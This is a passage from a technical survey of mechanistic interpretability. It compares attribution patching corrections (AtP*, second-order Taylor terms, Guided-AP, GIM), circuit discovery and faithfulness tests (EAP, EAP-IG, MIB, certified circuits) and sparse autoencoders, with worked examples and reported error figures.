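AtP\* handles this with a procedure called GradDrop, which repeats the estimate once for every layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer to zero, and then averages the absolute values. When GradDrop drops the layer that carries the indirect effect, the neuron's estimate is 10, so the average is no longer zero. In a 12-layer model the formula gives 10/11, or about 0.9. This is close to the true effect of 1 only by coincidence, since a 24-layer model would give 10/23, or about 0.4. GradDrop keeps the neuron from being overlooked but doesn't measure its effect. It also needs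 an extra backward pass for each layer, though reusing intermediate results roughly halves the number of passes.

Kramár and colleagues tested these methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one pair of prompts, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in for one prompt and the country Beijing is in for the other. For each method, they counted the forward passes needed to find the components with the largest true effects, including the passes spent checking candidates. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than the alternatives, such as patching random groups of components together, and AtP\* missed fewer important components than attribution patching did. The results were only somewhat worse when the pair consisted of two unrelated passages of text, where the patches are less precisely targeted.

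On the Barcelona prompts, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the attention weights. GradDrop improved the estimates for a few neurons, but the three clearest cases only partly support cancellation as the explanation. Two of these neurons had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of the direct ones. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop helped less over many prompt pairs, because cancellation tends to depend on the pair.

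AtP\* can still miss components, so Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the components it ranks low to get a statistical upper limit on the largest effect among them. They test how well AtP\* ranks components, but present no evidence of how closely its estimated effects match the true effects in size.

### The error on the five most important heads

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the size of the linear error in 14 combinations of six language models and three tasks. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Gemma-2-9B, with 9 billion. The tasks were indirect object identification, factual recall, and greater-than, in which a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" calls for a later year. For factual recall and greater-than, they corrupted the prompt by replacing its third token with a random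 one. The measured output was the log-probability of the correct next token.

They patched every attention head to find its true effect. They then averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest effects, and divided by the range of the true effects. An error of 20% therefore means that these estimates were off, on average, by a fifth of the distance between the lowest and highest true effects.

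Attribution patching's error ranged from 7.4% for Gemma-2-2B on the greater-than task to 68.7% for Pythia-410M on factual recall. The task mattered more than the size of the model. Errors were between 14.8% and 22.3% for all five models tested on indirect object identification, and between 41.6% and 68.7% for all five tested on factual recall. On factual recall, Gemma-2-9B had a higher error than the smaller Gemma-2-2B (60.8% against 51.7%). Part of the difference between tasks may come from how the inputs were corrupted, because a random token can disturb a sentence far more than a swapped name.

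### Local and network-level curvature

A component's effect passes through all the later layers, and each nonlinear step can add curvature. Suppose a unit is linear, but a later layer squares its output. The final output is then a curved function of the unit's value, so the linear estimate is wrong.

For MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang compared the second derivative of the neuron's own activation function (local curvature) with the second derivative of the model's final output with respect to the neuron's input (output curvature). In three models, output curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as local curvature, and the two had a correlation of only 0.04. Local curvature is therefore almost useless for predicting the error. Using it as a correction produced an error of more than 750%, which was worse than making no correction.

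They argue that AtP\* and other earlier methods fall short by using only this local quantity. That describes AtP\* poorly, because it recomputes the softmax exactly instead of approximating its curvature, and its GradDrop step alters the gradient through entire layers. But the measurements do show that correcting for the nonlinearity next to a component can leave most of the error in place.

### A second-order correction

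The correction that Zhang and Wang propose adds the next term of the Taylor expansion. With δ = a′ − a for the change in the activation,

M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder.

Attribution patching keeps only the first term on the right. The Hessian H now describes the curvature of the final output, so it covers all the layers after the patch. H is too large to compute in full, but the formula uses only the product Hδ. Differentiating M gives the gradient ∇M, and differentiating the single number ∇M·δ gives Hδ, so the correction takes one more backward pass than attribution patching.

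For M(a) = a² at a = 1, the true effect of a step of 1 is 2² − 1² = 3. The gradient is 2, so the linear estimate is 2. The second derivative is also 2, so the second-order correction is ½ · 2 · 1² = 1, which brings the estimate to 3. The corrected estimate is exact because a² has no terms above second order.

Zhang and Wang also use the correction to judge how far to trust the linear estimate. Their reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the estimate:

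score = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |∇M·δ|).

In the example, the reliability score is 1/2 = 0.5. Despite the name, a higher score means a less reliable estimate. Curvature changes the estimate little when the score is low, but when the score is near 1, the correction is about as large as the estimate and could reverse its sign.

If the output bends more sharply than a quadratic, a single correction leaves an error. For M(a) = a³ at a = 1 and a step of 1, the true effect is 7, the linear estimate is 3 and the corrected estimate is 6. Zhang and Wang therefore divide the change into K smaller steps and compute a new gradient and correction at each. Two steps give 2.25 + 4.5 = 6.75, which cuts the remaining error from 1 to ¼. They prove that the upper limit on the error shrinks as 1/K², provided that the curvature doesn't change too abruptly along the way.

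The extra steps matter when attention is saturated. For the weight that falls from 0.998 to 0.5, the linear estimate of the change is −0.015, and one correction brings it only to −0.059 because the curvature is also tiny where the sigmoid is flat. Five steps give −0.488, close to the true −0.498. The reliability score at the starting point is about 3, which indicates the problem even though one correction can't fix it.

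The correction would have no effect in a plain ReLU network, because the network's second derivative is zero except at the kinks. The language models in these tests have smooth activation functions, and softmax and layer normalisation are normally smooth too.

### Successes and failures of the correction

These are some of the errors on the five most important heads, in percent:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
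|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, greater-than | 7.4 | 0.6 | – |
| GPT-2 Small, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| GPT-2 Small, greater-than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual recall | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

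The correction works well for most models on indirect object identification, where five steps reduce Llama-3.1-8B's error from 19.8% to 3.5%. On factual recall, the same model's error falls only from 53.2% to 48.7%, so the estimates for the most important heads remain badly wrong. The best result, 0.6% for Gemma-2-2B on greater-than, is hard to interpret. Zhang and Wang leave out the other methods there because the task needs two-digit numbers that are single tokens, and Gemma splits them into several.

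For Pythia-410M on indirect object identification, one correction raises the error from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang explain that the change in activation is too large for a quadratic to fit, so the correction overshoots. Five steps bring the error only slightly below its uncorrected level.

The error should vanish with enough steps, because the sum approaches the integral of the gradient along the path, which equals the true effect. The same should hold for integrated gradients applied to one head at a time, but on this Pythia task that method left an error of 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. On factual recall with Gemma-2-2B, it left 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction's 40.7%. Curvature can't explain errors that remain after so many steps unless the output changes very abruptly somewhere along the path. The estimates and the reference measurements may also differ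 in some way the theory doesn't cover.

The five-step correction also takes more computation than exact patching. Zhang and Wang count 10 backward passes per head for the correction, while patching a head exactly takes one forward pass. A correction can save time only if one computation serves many components. They describe such a shortcut, in which a single product Hδ, with all the components changing together, gives every component's correction.

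This shortcut mixes interactions between variables into the estimate for each one. For example, suppose M = a·b, where a and b both start at 1 and increase by 1. Patching a alone raises M from 1 to 2, so the linear estimate of the increase, 1, is exact. The joint product also includes the interaction between a and b, which wrongly adds ½ to the estimate for a.

Zhang and Wang recommend computing the reliability score for every component and correcting only those with high scores. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, they report that this captured 97% of the benefit with 28% of the computation. But the score contains δᵀHδ, the same quantity as the correction, so anyone who has computed the score already has the one-step correction. The score can save time only when it is used to choose which components get a slower method, such as extra steps or exact patching.

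It is a rough guide for that use. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

### Head L4H11

Zhang and Wang use L4H11, an attention head in GPT-2 Small, to show how an error can change a ranking. They call L4H11 a duplicate-token head, one that detects a repeated word, which helps find the name that occurs twice. Averaged over 50 prompts, its true effect was 0.765, the seventh largest among the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads for closer study would have dropped it.

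One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score was (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174 = 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3. This was high enough to clearly flag the problem but too low to reflect its full size, since the true error was 3.4 times the linear estimate.

With L4H11 restored, the corrected top 20 contained the same heads as the true top 20. Attribution patching had found 19 of them. The order of all 144 heads barely changed, and its rank correlation with the true order went from 0.568 to 0.567. The correction is therefore most useful near a cutoff, where one misplaced head changes which components a researcher studies.

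### Relevance patching and GIM

Two other methods change the backward pass and need no second derivatives. Relevance patching, or RelP, multiplies the change in an activation by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of by the gradient. For Swish at x = 1, the output is 0.73 and the slope is 0.93, while the basic LRP rule uses the ratio of output to input, 0.73/1. If a patch lowers x to 0, the output falls by 0.73, so the ratio gives the exact change and the slope overestimates it. If a patch raises x to 2, the output rises by 1.03 and the slope is closer, so which coefficient is more accurate depends on the patch.

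Zhang and Wang say RelP gives more faithful results when searching for circuits, but they leave it out of their comparison because it scores components at a different level of detail. Their figures therefore don't show whether RelP estimates single effects more accurately.

GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, addresses how softmax redistributes attention. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens, each with a value of 10, so its output is 10. Lowering one token's attention score shifts weight to the other, and the output stays at 10. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, even though the two tokens supply the entire output. Zhang and Wang call this compensation self-repair. GIM removes the part of the softmax gradient that represents it, so that both tokens can receive attribution.

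However, zero is the right answer when only one of the two scores is patched. GIM sacrifices some agreement with single patches to reveal components that can substitute for each other. This may be why it does poorly in Zhang and Wang's main comparison, where its error on the top five heads was higher than attribution patching's in 12 of 13 cases. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, the error was 54.7% with GIM and 18.1% with attribution patching. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that GIM was designed for a different purpose, finding the connections that make up a faithful circuit.

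In another of their comparisons, GIM beat attribution patching. Across all of Pythia-410M's heads, GIM's typical error was 2.6%, against 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP\* and 1.0% for the one-step correction. The ranking changes because this comparison gives every head equal weight, while the main one considers only the five with the largest effects. An estimate that is exact for 99 unimportant heads but half the true size for the one that matters has a median error of zero.

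Zhang and Wang's own method also looks better or worse depending on which heads are measured. In Gemma-2-2B, one correction cut the median error across all heads by 90%, from 7.4% to 0.8%. For the five most important heads on factual recall, it cut the error by about a sixth, from 51.7% to 43.2%. The figure for the top heads is more relevant to someone investigating what drives a behaviour, because those are the heads they will study.

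### Guided-AP

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) proposes learning the errors from a small sample of real patches, which give exact measurements. On a single prompt, the errors of many components often have the same sign. If most estimates are slightly too low, the sample shows by how much, and one adjustment improves the rest.

Their method, Guided-AP, first computes a linear estimate for each of the 14,336 neurons in one MLP layer of Gemma-2-9B. It then patches 64 neurons, drawn equally from eight groups with different sizes of estimate, and adds the median of the 64 errors to the estimate of every neuron it doesn't patch. It uses another 192 exact patches on the neurons with the largest estimates.

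Using the median keeps a few large errors from distorting the adjustment. If five sampled errors are −0.03, −0.02, −0.02, −0.01 and 0.5, their median is −0.02, which is close to the error for most of the neurons. Their mean is 0.084, which would shift most estimates in the wrong direction. The median did better than the mean in all nine combinations of model and task.

Zhang and colleagues compared Guided-AP with an alternative that uses the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates, and makes no adjustments. Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on indirect object identification, 26% lower on factual recall and 20% lower on subject–verb agreement. With Qwen3-32B, a larger model, it was 14% to 18% lower. Both methods found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the improvement is mostly in the estimates of the many smaller effects.

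The linear error was already small in this setting. Summed over all neurons, the absolute errors were 1.4% to 1.8% of the absolute effects for attribution patching, and 0.7% to 1.2% for Guided-AP. These figures are compatible with the errors of up to 68.7% for the most important heads, because replacing one neuron's value is usually a much smaller step than replacing a whole head's output, and the errors are measured differently.

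In the same comparison, five steps of the second-order correction took about 169 seconds per layer for 256 neurons, while exactly patching all 14,336 neurons took 53 to 125 seconds, depending on the task. Guided-AP took one to three seconds. For single neurons, the five-step correction was slower and less accurate than the exact patching it was meant to replace.

Guided-AP can also use errors measured on one set of prompts to correct estimates on another. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts for each model and task, averaged each head's errors, and used the averages to adjust that head's mean estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual recall, this lowered the error of the mean effects by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, with no patching on the new prompts. In the settings where the adjustment helps, they project that it saves more compute than the initial measurements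 require after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

On indirect object identification with Qwen2.5-7B, the same procedure raised the error by 52%. An adjustment helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true error is 0.1, an adjustment of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but an adjustment of 0.3 leaves 0.2. Zhang and colleagues had measured each head's error on the prompts where its estimate was large, and they suspect those errors were not typical of the same heads on other prompts.

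Kramár and colleagues, Zhang and Wang, and Zhang and colleagues each evaluate their own methods. Zhang and Wang had to write their own version of AtP\* because they found no official code. The rankings among the corrections are therefore less certain than the finding that plain attribution patching can miss important components. Kramár and colleagues reached that finding, and so did Zhang and Wang, using different tests.

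All these corrections estimate the effect of patching one component at a time, and even the exact effect can mislead. Nanda describes backup heads in GPT-2 Small that take over when another head stops working, so patching only the original head may change little. As in the OR network, removing either of two components from the clean run can have no effect, while removing both changes the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that accurate single-component effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit, which requires patching many components together.

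## Do circuits tested by intervention give a more faithful account?

A circuit is a set of components and connections in a network that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. An attribution score indicates how much a component matters to the output. Researchers who propose a circuit also specify what each component computes and which later components use the result. If they are right, changing one component's result should change the later ones in a predictable way, so they can test the claim by intervening inside the network.

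### A car detector and a rule for names

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) give an early example in *Zoom In*, a filter in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cars. It takes input from window, car-body and wheel filters in the previous layer, through weights that depend on position. Windows raise the car filter's value in the upper part of its field and lower it in the lower part, while wheels do the reverse, so the filter responds most strongly to windows above wheels. A Grad-CAM heatmap could mark the car but couldn't show this arrangement, because Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight for all positions. Olah and colleagues read the arrangement from the network's weights, which explains the car filter but doesn't measure how much the final class score depends on that filter.

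Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a whole behaviour, the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small. For a prompt such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a simple rule is enough: find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of the model's 144 attention heads implement this rule, in three steps:

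1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record where it was. Induction heads supply the same information by a longer route. They attend to the word after the first "John", where previous-token heads have left a copy of the name.
2. At the last word, four S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) collect this record from the second "John". They pass it to the name-mover heads, whose attention to "John" then falls.
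3. The name-mover heads, also at the last word, attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, a form of activation patching that replaces a head's value only along chosen paths. One later component receives the replaced value, while the other heads still receive the original. The replacement values came from the same sentence with its names changed to three unrelated ones. Patching the direct paths to the output revealed the name movers. Patching the paths into the name movers' queries then revealed the S-inhibition heads, and patching the paths into those heads' values revealed the duplicate-token and induction heads.

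Wang and colleagues also tested what information the heads pass on. When they changed only the position recorded by the duplicate-token and induction heads, the drop in the model's preference for the right name was at least 88% as large as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop. Attribution scores for these heads could not have shown that the information they pass on is mostly about position.

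Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to design examples that mislead the model by repeating the correct name. With an extra sentence such as "Mary had a good day", GPT-2 Small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. Repeating "John" instead gave an error rate of 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone wasn't the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit. They also don't explain the MLP layers, although the model can't do the task when every MLP layer after the first is knocked out.

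### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit as a whole, Wang and colleagues ran the model with every head outside it knocked out, meaning that they replaced the head's output with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. Write F(C) for the average difference between the scores of the right and the wrong name when only circuit C is working, and F(M) for the full model, where the difference is 3.56. They then apply three tests:

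- Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance.
- Completeness requires |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| to be small for every set K of heads in the circuit, where "\ K" means that the heads in K are also knocked out.
- Minimality requires that, for each head v in the circuit, there is some set K for which knocking out v as well as K clearly changes the circuit's performance.

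Completeness matters because networks contain redundant components. Suppose a model has two identical circuits and needs only one of them to do a task. Either circuit alone is faithful, but the model still works when that circuit is knocked out, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. GPT-2 Small behaves similarly. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads, the score difference fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying. The team added eight of these backup heads to the circuit.

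The circuit still fails the completeness test. Random sets K and whole classes of heads produced small differences, but a search for the worst case found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. Every head passed the minimality test, though some changed performance by only about 1%.

A smaller circuit that left out the backup heads and the heads that push the output away from the right name had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1. By faithfulness alone, it would be a better explanation than the larger circuit, but random knockouts reveal much more easily that it is incomplete. How well a circuit reproduces the output is therefore poor evidence of how much of the mechanism it contains.

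### Causal abstraction

These tests measure whether the circuit contains the right heads, but they don't check the description of what those heads do. Causal abstraction is a formal standard for judging that description. Researchers write the proposed algorithm as a small program and match each of its variables to some of the network's activations. In an interchange intervention, they run the program and the network on one input, but set one variable and its matching activations to the values they take on a second input. The program is a faithful abstraction of the network to the extent that their outputs agree across many pairs of inputs.

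*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that study internal mechanisms, uses addition as an example. A program that carries the one sets its carry variable to 1 for 17 + 25 and to 0 for 30 + 47. Setting the variable to 0 while the program adds 17 and 25 changes its output from 42 to 32. If a language model represents the carry in the activations that researchers have matched to this variable, replacing those activations during 17 + 25 with the ones from 30 + 47 should also make the model answer 32.

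In Llama-3.1 8B, intervening on the activations that best matched the carry variable produced the predicted answer in 65% of cases. Carrying the one is therefore at most a partial description of how the model adds, unless the search missed the right activations. On easy multiple-choice science questions, the same test for a variable that holds the answer succeeded in 100% of cases. That hypothesis is less demanding, because a model must represent its answer somewhere before giving it.

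An interchange intervention can also separate the two earlier networks for AND, max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and x₁ + x₂ − 1 + max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). Suppose the hypothesis is that a network computes OR in its ReLU and subtracts it from x₁ + x₂. On input (1, 1), replacing the value of OR with its value from (0, 0) should then give 2 − 0 = 2. Replacing the ReLU's output in the same way gives 2 in the second network but 0 in the first, so the hypothesis fits only the second.

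### Automated search and the return of the gradient

Finding a circuit by hand takes months of experiments on one task, so researchers have automated the search. They usually treat the model as a graph and score its edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another. GPT-2 Small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each pair has three edges because the later head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. Patching these 28,512 edges one at a time would require a separate run of the model for each edge on each prompt.

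Edge attribution patching, or EAP, avoids this with the linear approximation that attribution patching uses for components. For an edge from component u to component v,

score(u, v) = (a′ᵤ − aᵤ) · ∂M/∂(input of v),

where aᵤ and a′ᵤ are u's outputs on the clean and the corrupted prompt, and M is the measured output. The search then keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that the formula is essentially gradient × input, so EAP also fails under saturation.

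The same paper proposes EAP-IG, which uses the same fix as integrated gradients. It blends the token embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, computes the gradient for each blend, and averages the results. It usually needs about five blends, so it still takes far less computation than patching every edge.

The average gradient doesn't estimate the effect of a single edge, however, because blending the prompts changes all the activations together. Suppose two components output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the rest of the model computes AND or OR from them. Patching one component lowers the output by 1 for AND and by 0 for OR. EAP estimates both effects correctly. EAP-IG gives each component a score of ½ in both cases, which is wrong for a single patch. But for OR, ½ is more useful than EAP's score of 0, since a circuit that left out both components would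 fail.

*EAP-GP* (2025) replaces the straight line between the prompts with a path that adapts to the gradients to avoid flat regions. The reported improvement depends on the task. A circuit for naming a country's capital, limited to 0.8% of the edges, scored 44.0% with EAP, 74.9% with EAP-IG and 83.5% with EAP-GP. For the indirect-object task with 3.2% of the edges, the scores were 85.2%, 85.5% and 88.1%, in the same order. On subject–verb agreement with 2% of the edges, EAP-IG did slightly better than EAP-GP.

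These methods find where a computation happens but don't identify what it is. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) observes that explaining the components still largely requires human analysis. In that respect, an automatically found circuit is closer to a heatmap over the model's connections than to Wang and colleagues' account.

### Gradient scores against exact patching

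MIB compares these methods by the behaviour of the circuits they select. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit as the share of the model's performance that it recovers:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the difference between the scores of two answers and ∅ is the model with every edge replaced. They build circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, plot f against size, and measure the area between this curve and 1. A method whose circuits match the model at every size would score 0. These are some of the results, with values from a corrupted prompt replacing the excluded edges:

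| Method | GPT-2 Small, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, indirect object | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1 8B, hard science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, blended prompts | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.37 |

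Exact patching is the best method for GPT-2 Small but does much worse than its approximations for Qwen. Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching on fewer prompts because it is slow, which may explain part of the difference. They also point out that exact patching measures the effect of each edge alone, while a circuit leaves out thousands at once. So correcting the linear error might not have improved these results.

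EAP-IG did best on average, but plain EAP was ahead on the hardest task in the table. Mueller and colleagues could check the edges directly in a model trained to contain a known circuit. A score of 1 means a method ranks every true edge above all the others, and 0.5 is chance. EAP scored 0.73 and EAP-IG with blended activations 0.81, while exact patching scored 0.28, below chance.

### Statistical tests and the choice of replacement

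In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) apply three strict tests to six published circuits. The first checks whether the circuit and the model are equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. The second checks whether the model without the circuit retains any information about the full model's performance. The third adds random paths to the circuit and checks whether each of the circuit's original edges matters more than the added ones.

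Two circuits that programmers had built into small models passed all three tests. The circuit for the indirect-object task and a circuit in GPT-2 Small for the greater-than task failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the indirect-object circuit and 50% from the greater-than circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

Failing the first test isn't serious in itself, because the test counts how often the model does better than the circuit but not by how much. A circuit that did slightly worse on every prompt would fail. Both circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. They clearly capture something important, but they include unnecessary edges and leave out information that the model uses.

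The results also depend on what replaces the removed parts. When Shi and colleagues used activations from a corrupted prompt, knocking out either of these two circuits did more damage than replacing the entire model. When they used zeros instead, neither did. In MIB, EAP scored 0.03 on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small when it used corrupted prompts to find the circuit, but 0.29 when it used average activations. Mueller and colleagues tested both circuits with corrupted prompts, so the second was found with one kind of replacement and tested with another.

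How to corrupt an image is less clear, since there is no equivalent of swapping two names. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) proposes Vi-CD, which finds circuits for individual classes in vision transformers by activation patching. Its corrupted images are designed to remove the evidence of the object while avoiding unnatural artefacts. Choosing a corrupted image poses the same problem as choosing a baseline for a heatmap, except that the choice is now part of the test rather than the explanation.

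### Unstable circuits

A circuit for a task should not depend much on which examples of the task researchers use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Even when they patched the edges of GPT-2 Small exactly, an edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation often close to half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the linear approximation made the scores noisier relative to their mean.

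They then drew 100 random samples from each set of prompts and used each sample to search for a circuit. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of shared edges by the number of edges that appear in either circuit. The average over models and tasks was 0.56. At that score, two circuits of 100 edges each share about 72 edges. Paraphrasing the prompts gave more stable results, with an average of 0.80, or about 89 shared edges.

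Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. For the greater-than task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges and another found a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three edges, an overlap of 0.086. Neither was clearly better, since they disagreed with the full model on 19% and 20% of the prompts.

Many of the circuits in this study were poor explanations. On the indirect-object task in the same model, all seven settings produced circuits that disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Bad circuits can be expected to differ from one another, so their differences don't show that good circuits would differ too. Méloux and colleagues also caution that instability may come from small samples and approximation error. They recommend that researchers report how much a circuit changes under resampling, and tentatively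 suggest calling it stable only if the average overlap is at least 0.8. The entries in a 2025 competition based on MIB suggest a partial remedy. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both worked particularly well.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

More data can't help if several circuits fit equally well. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example. A network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs the XOR of six nodes with the values

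x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ XOR x₂, x₁ XOR x₂ and 0.

The repeated values cancel, so the output is always x₂. Two circuits with no node in common each give this output. One is the first node alone, and the other is the second and fourth nodes together, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂.

If knocking out a node means setting it to 0, both circuits also pass all three of Wang and colleagues' tests. Each matches the network on every input. Knocking out any of a circuit's nodes changes the circuit's output and the network's output in the same way, so the two still match, and no node is unnecessary. Changing any one of the six nodes changes the network's output, so there is no better reason to call the first node the mechanism, even though the first circuit is smaller.

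### Proven and certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues address a different weakness: researchers usually test a circuit on a limited set of inputs. They give a verification program two copies of a network, one complete and one restricted to the circuit, which both receive the same input. The program computes bounds on the difference between their outputs for every input within a given distance of the test images. Like a gradient estimate, this method approximates the nonlinear steps, but its bounds are guaranteed to contain the true difference.

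They compared this method with an ordinary search that checks only sample inputs, using small image classifiers and four datasets. Only 9.5% to 46.5% of the circuits from the ordinary search stayed close to the network over the whole range of inputs. All the circuits from the verified method did, because the method guarantees it, and they were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they averaged 19.2 filters, compared with 16.5 for the ordinary search, but each took about 50 minutes to find instead of a fraction of a second.

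The same technique can prove that a circuit's output stays close to the network's for every value the excluded parts can take over a range of inputs, so the result doesn't depend on which replacement values are chosen. Circuits found by replacing the excluded parts with zeros or averages passed this test only 33% to 63% of the time. Such proofs are the strongest guarantees available for a circuit's faithfulness, but current verification programs can't handle large models. The proofs also cover only outputs, so both circuits in the XOR example would pass.

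Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with instability in larger models. They repeat an existing search 1,000 times, each time randomly deleting some of the examples, and keep only the components that appear consistently. If the search deletes each example with probability p and a component must appear in more than a fraction τ of the runs, the decision to include it is guaranteed to survive

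r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

additions, deletions or substitutions of examples, with 99.9% confidence. For images they use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. The default guarantee therefore covers a change to one example, though they report values of up to 59 with larger datasets.

With EAP-IG as the underlying search, the certified circuits in GPT-2 Small reached the same perfect accuracy on three tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges than the ordinary ones. This suggests that many of the unstable edges were unnecessary. But certification shows only that the search is stable, so a search that always missed the same important head would also produce certified circuits.

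The results for image classifiers should be read with more caution. In ResNet-101, a certified circuit for one class of ImageNet photographs kept about a third of the channels and identified 95% of that class's images, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. Anani and colleagues treat the higher accuracy as an improvement, but they test each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always named that class would score 100%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, the full network classified 7% of the images correctly and the certified circuits 94%. The circuits must therefore have disagreed with the network they were meant to explain on at least 87% of those images.

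## Can a network be replaced by a model whose parts add up linearly?

Researchers who find a circuit of attention heads still have to work out what each head does, and one head may do many unrelated things. Single neurons are smaller but often no easier to interpret, because many respond to several unrelated concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives a common explanation, called superposition, which is that a language model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons.

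Two neurons can represent three concepts, for example, if the model represents Texas as (1, 0), rhyme as (0, 1) and arithmetic as (0.7, 0.7). If only one concept is present at a time, the two values together identify it, but the first neuron's value alone doesn't, because that neuron responds to both Texas and arithmetic.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to undo this mixing. It is a small network trained to reproduce a list of activations x by way of a much wider layer, whose units are called features:

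z = ReLU(W_enc x + b), x̂ = W_dec z.

A feature's encoder vector determines when the feature is active. Its decoder vector is what the feature adds to the reconstruction x̂, in proportion to its strength zᵢ. Training minimises

‖x̂ − x‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero for any one input. In the example above, reproducing (0.7, 0.7) with the features for Texas and rhyme adds a penalty of 1.4λ. A separate feature for arithmetic, with (0.7, 0.7) as its decoder vector, adds only λ, so training favours the separate feature. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

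An SAE describes what the activations contain but not how the model computed them. The signal still passes through an MLP layer between the SAE features of one layer and those of the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an SAE feature typically combines very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Sparse feature circuits, which have SAE features as their components, use attribution patching to estimate effects across these layers, so the estimates contain the error from its linear approximation. Zhang and Wang add that the SAE's encoder also introduces curvature, which they have not measured.

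A transcoder replaces the MLP layer itself. It has the same wide, mostly inactive layer of features, but it receives the MLP's input and learns to produce the MLP's output. *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025), which applies the method to models of biological cells, gives the objective as

‖ŷ − MLP(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

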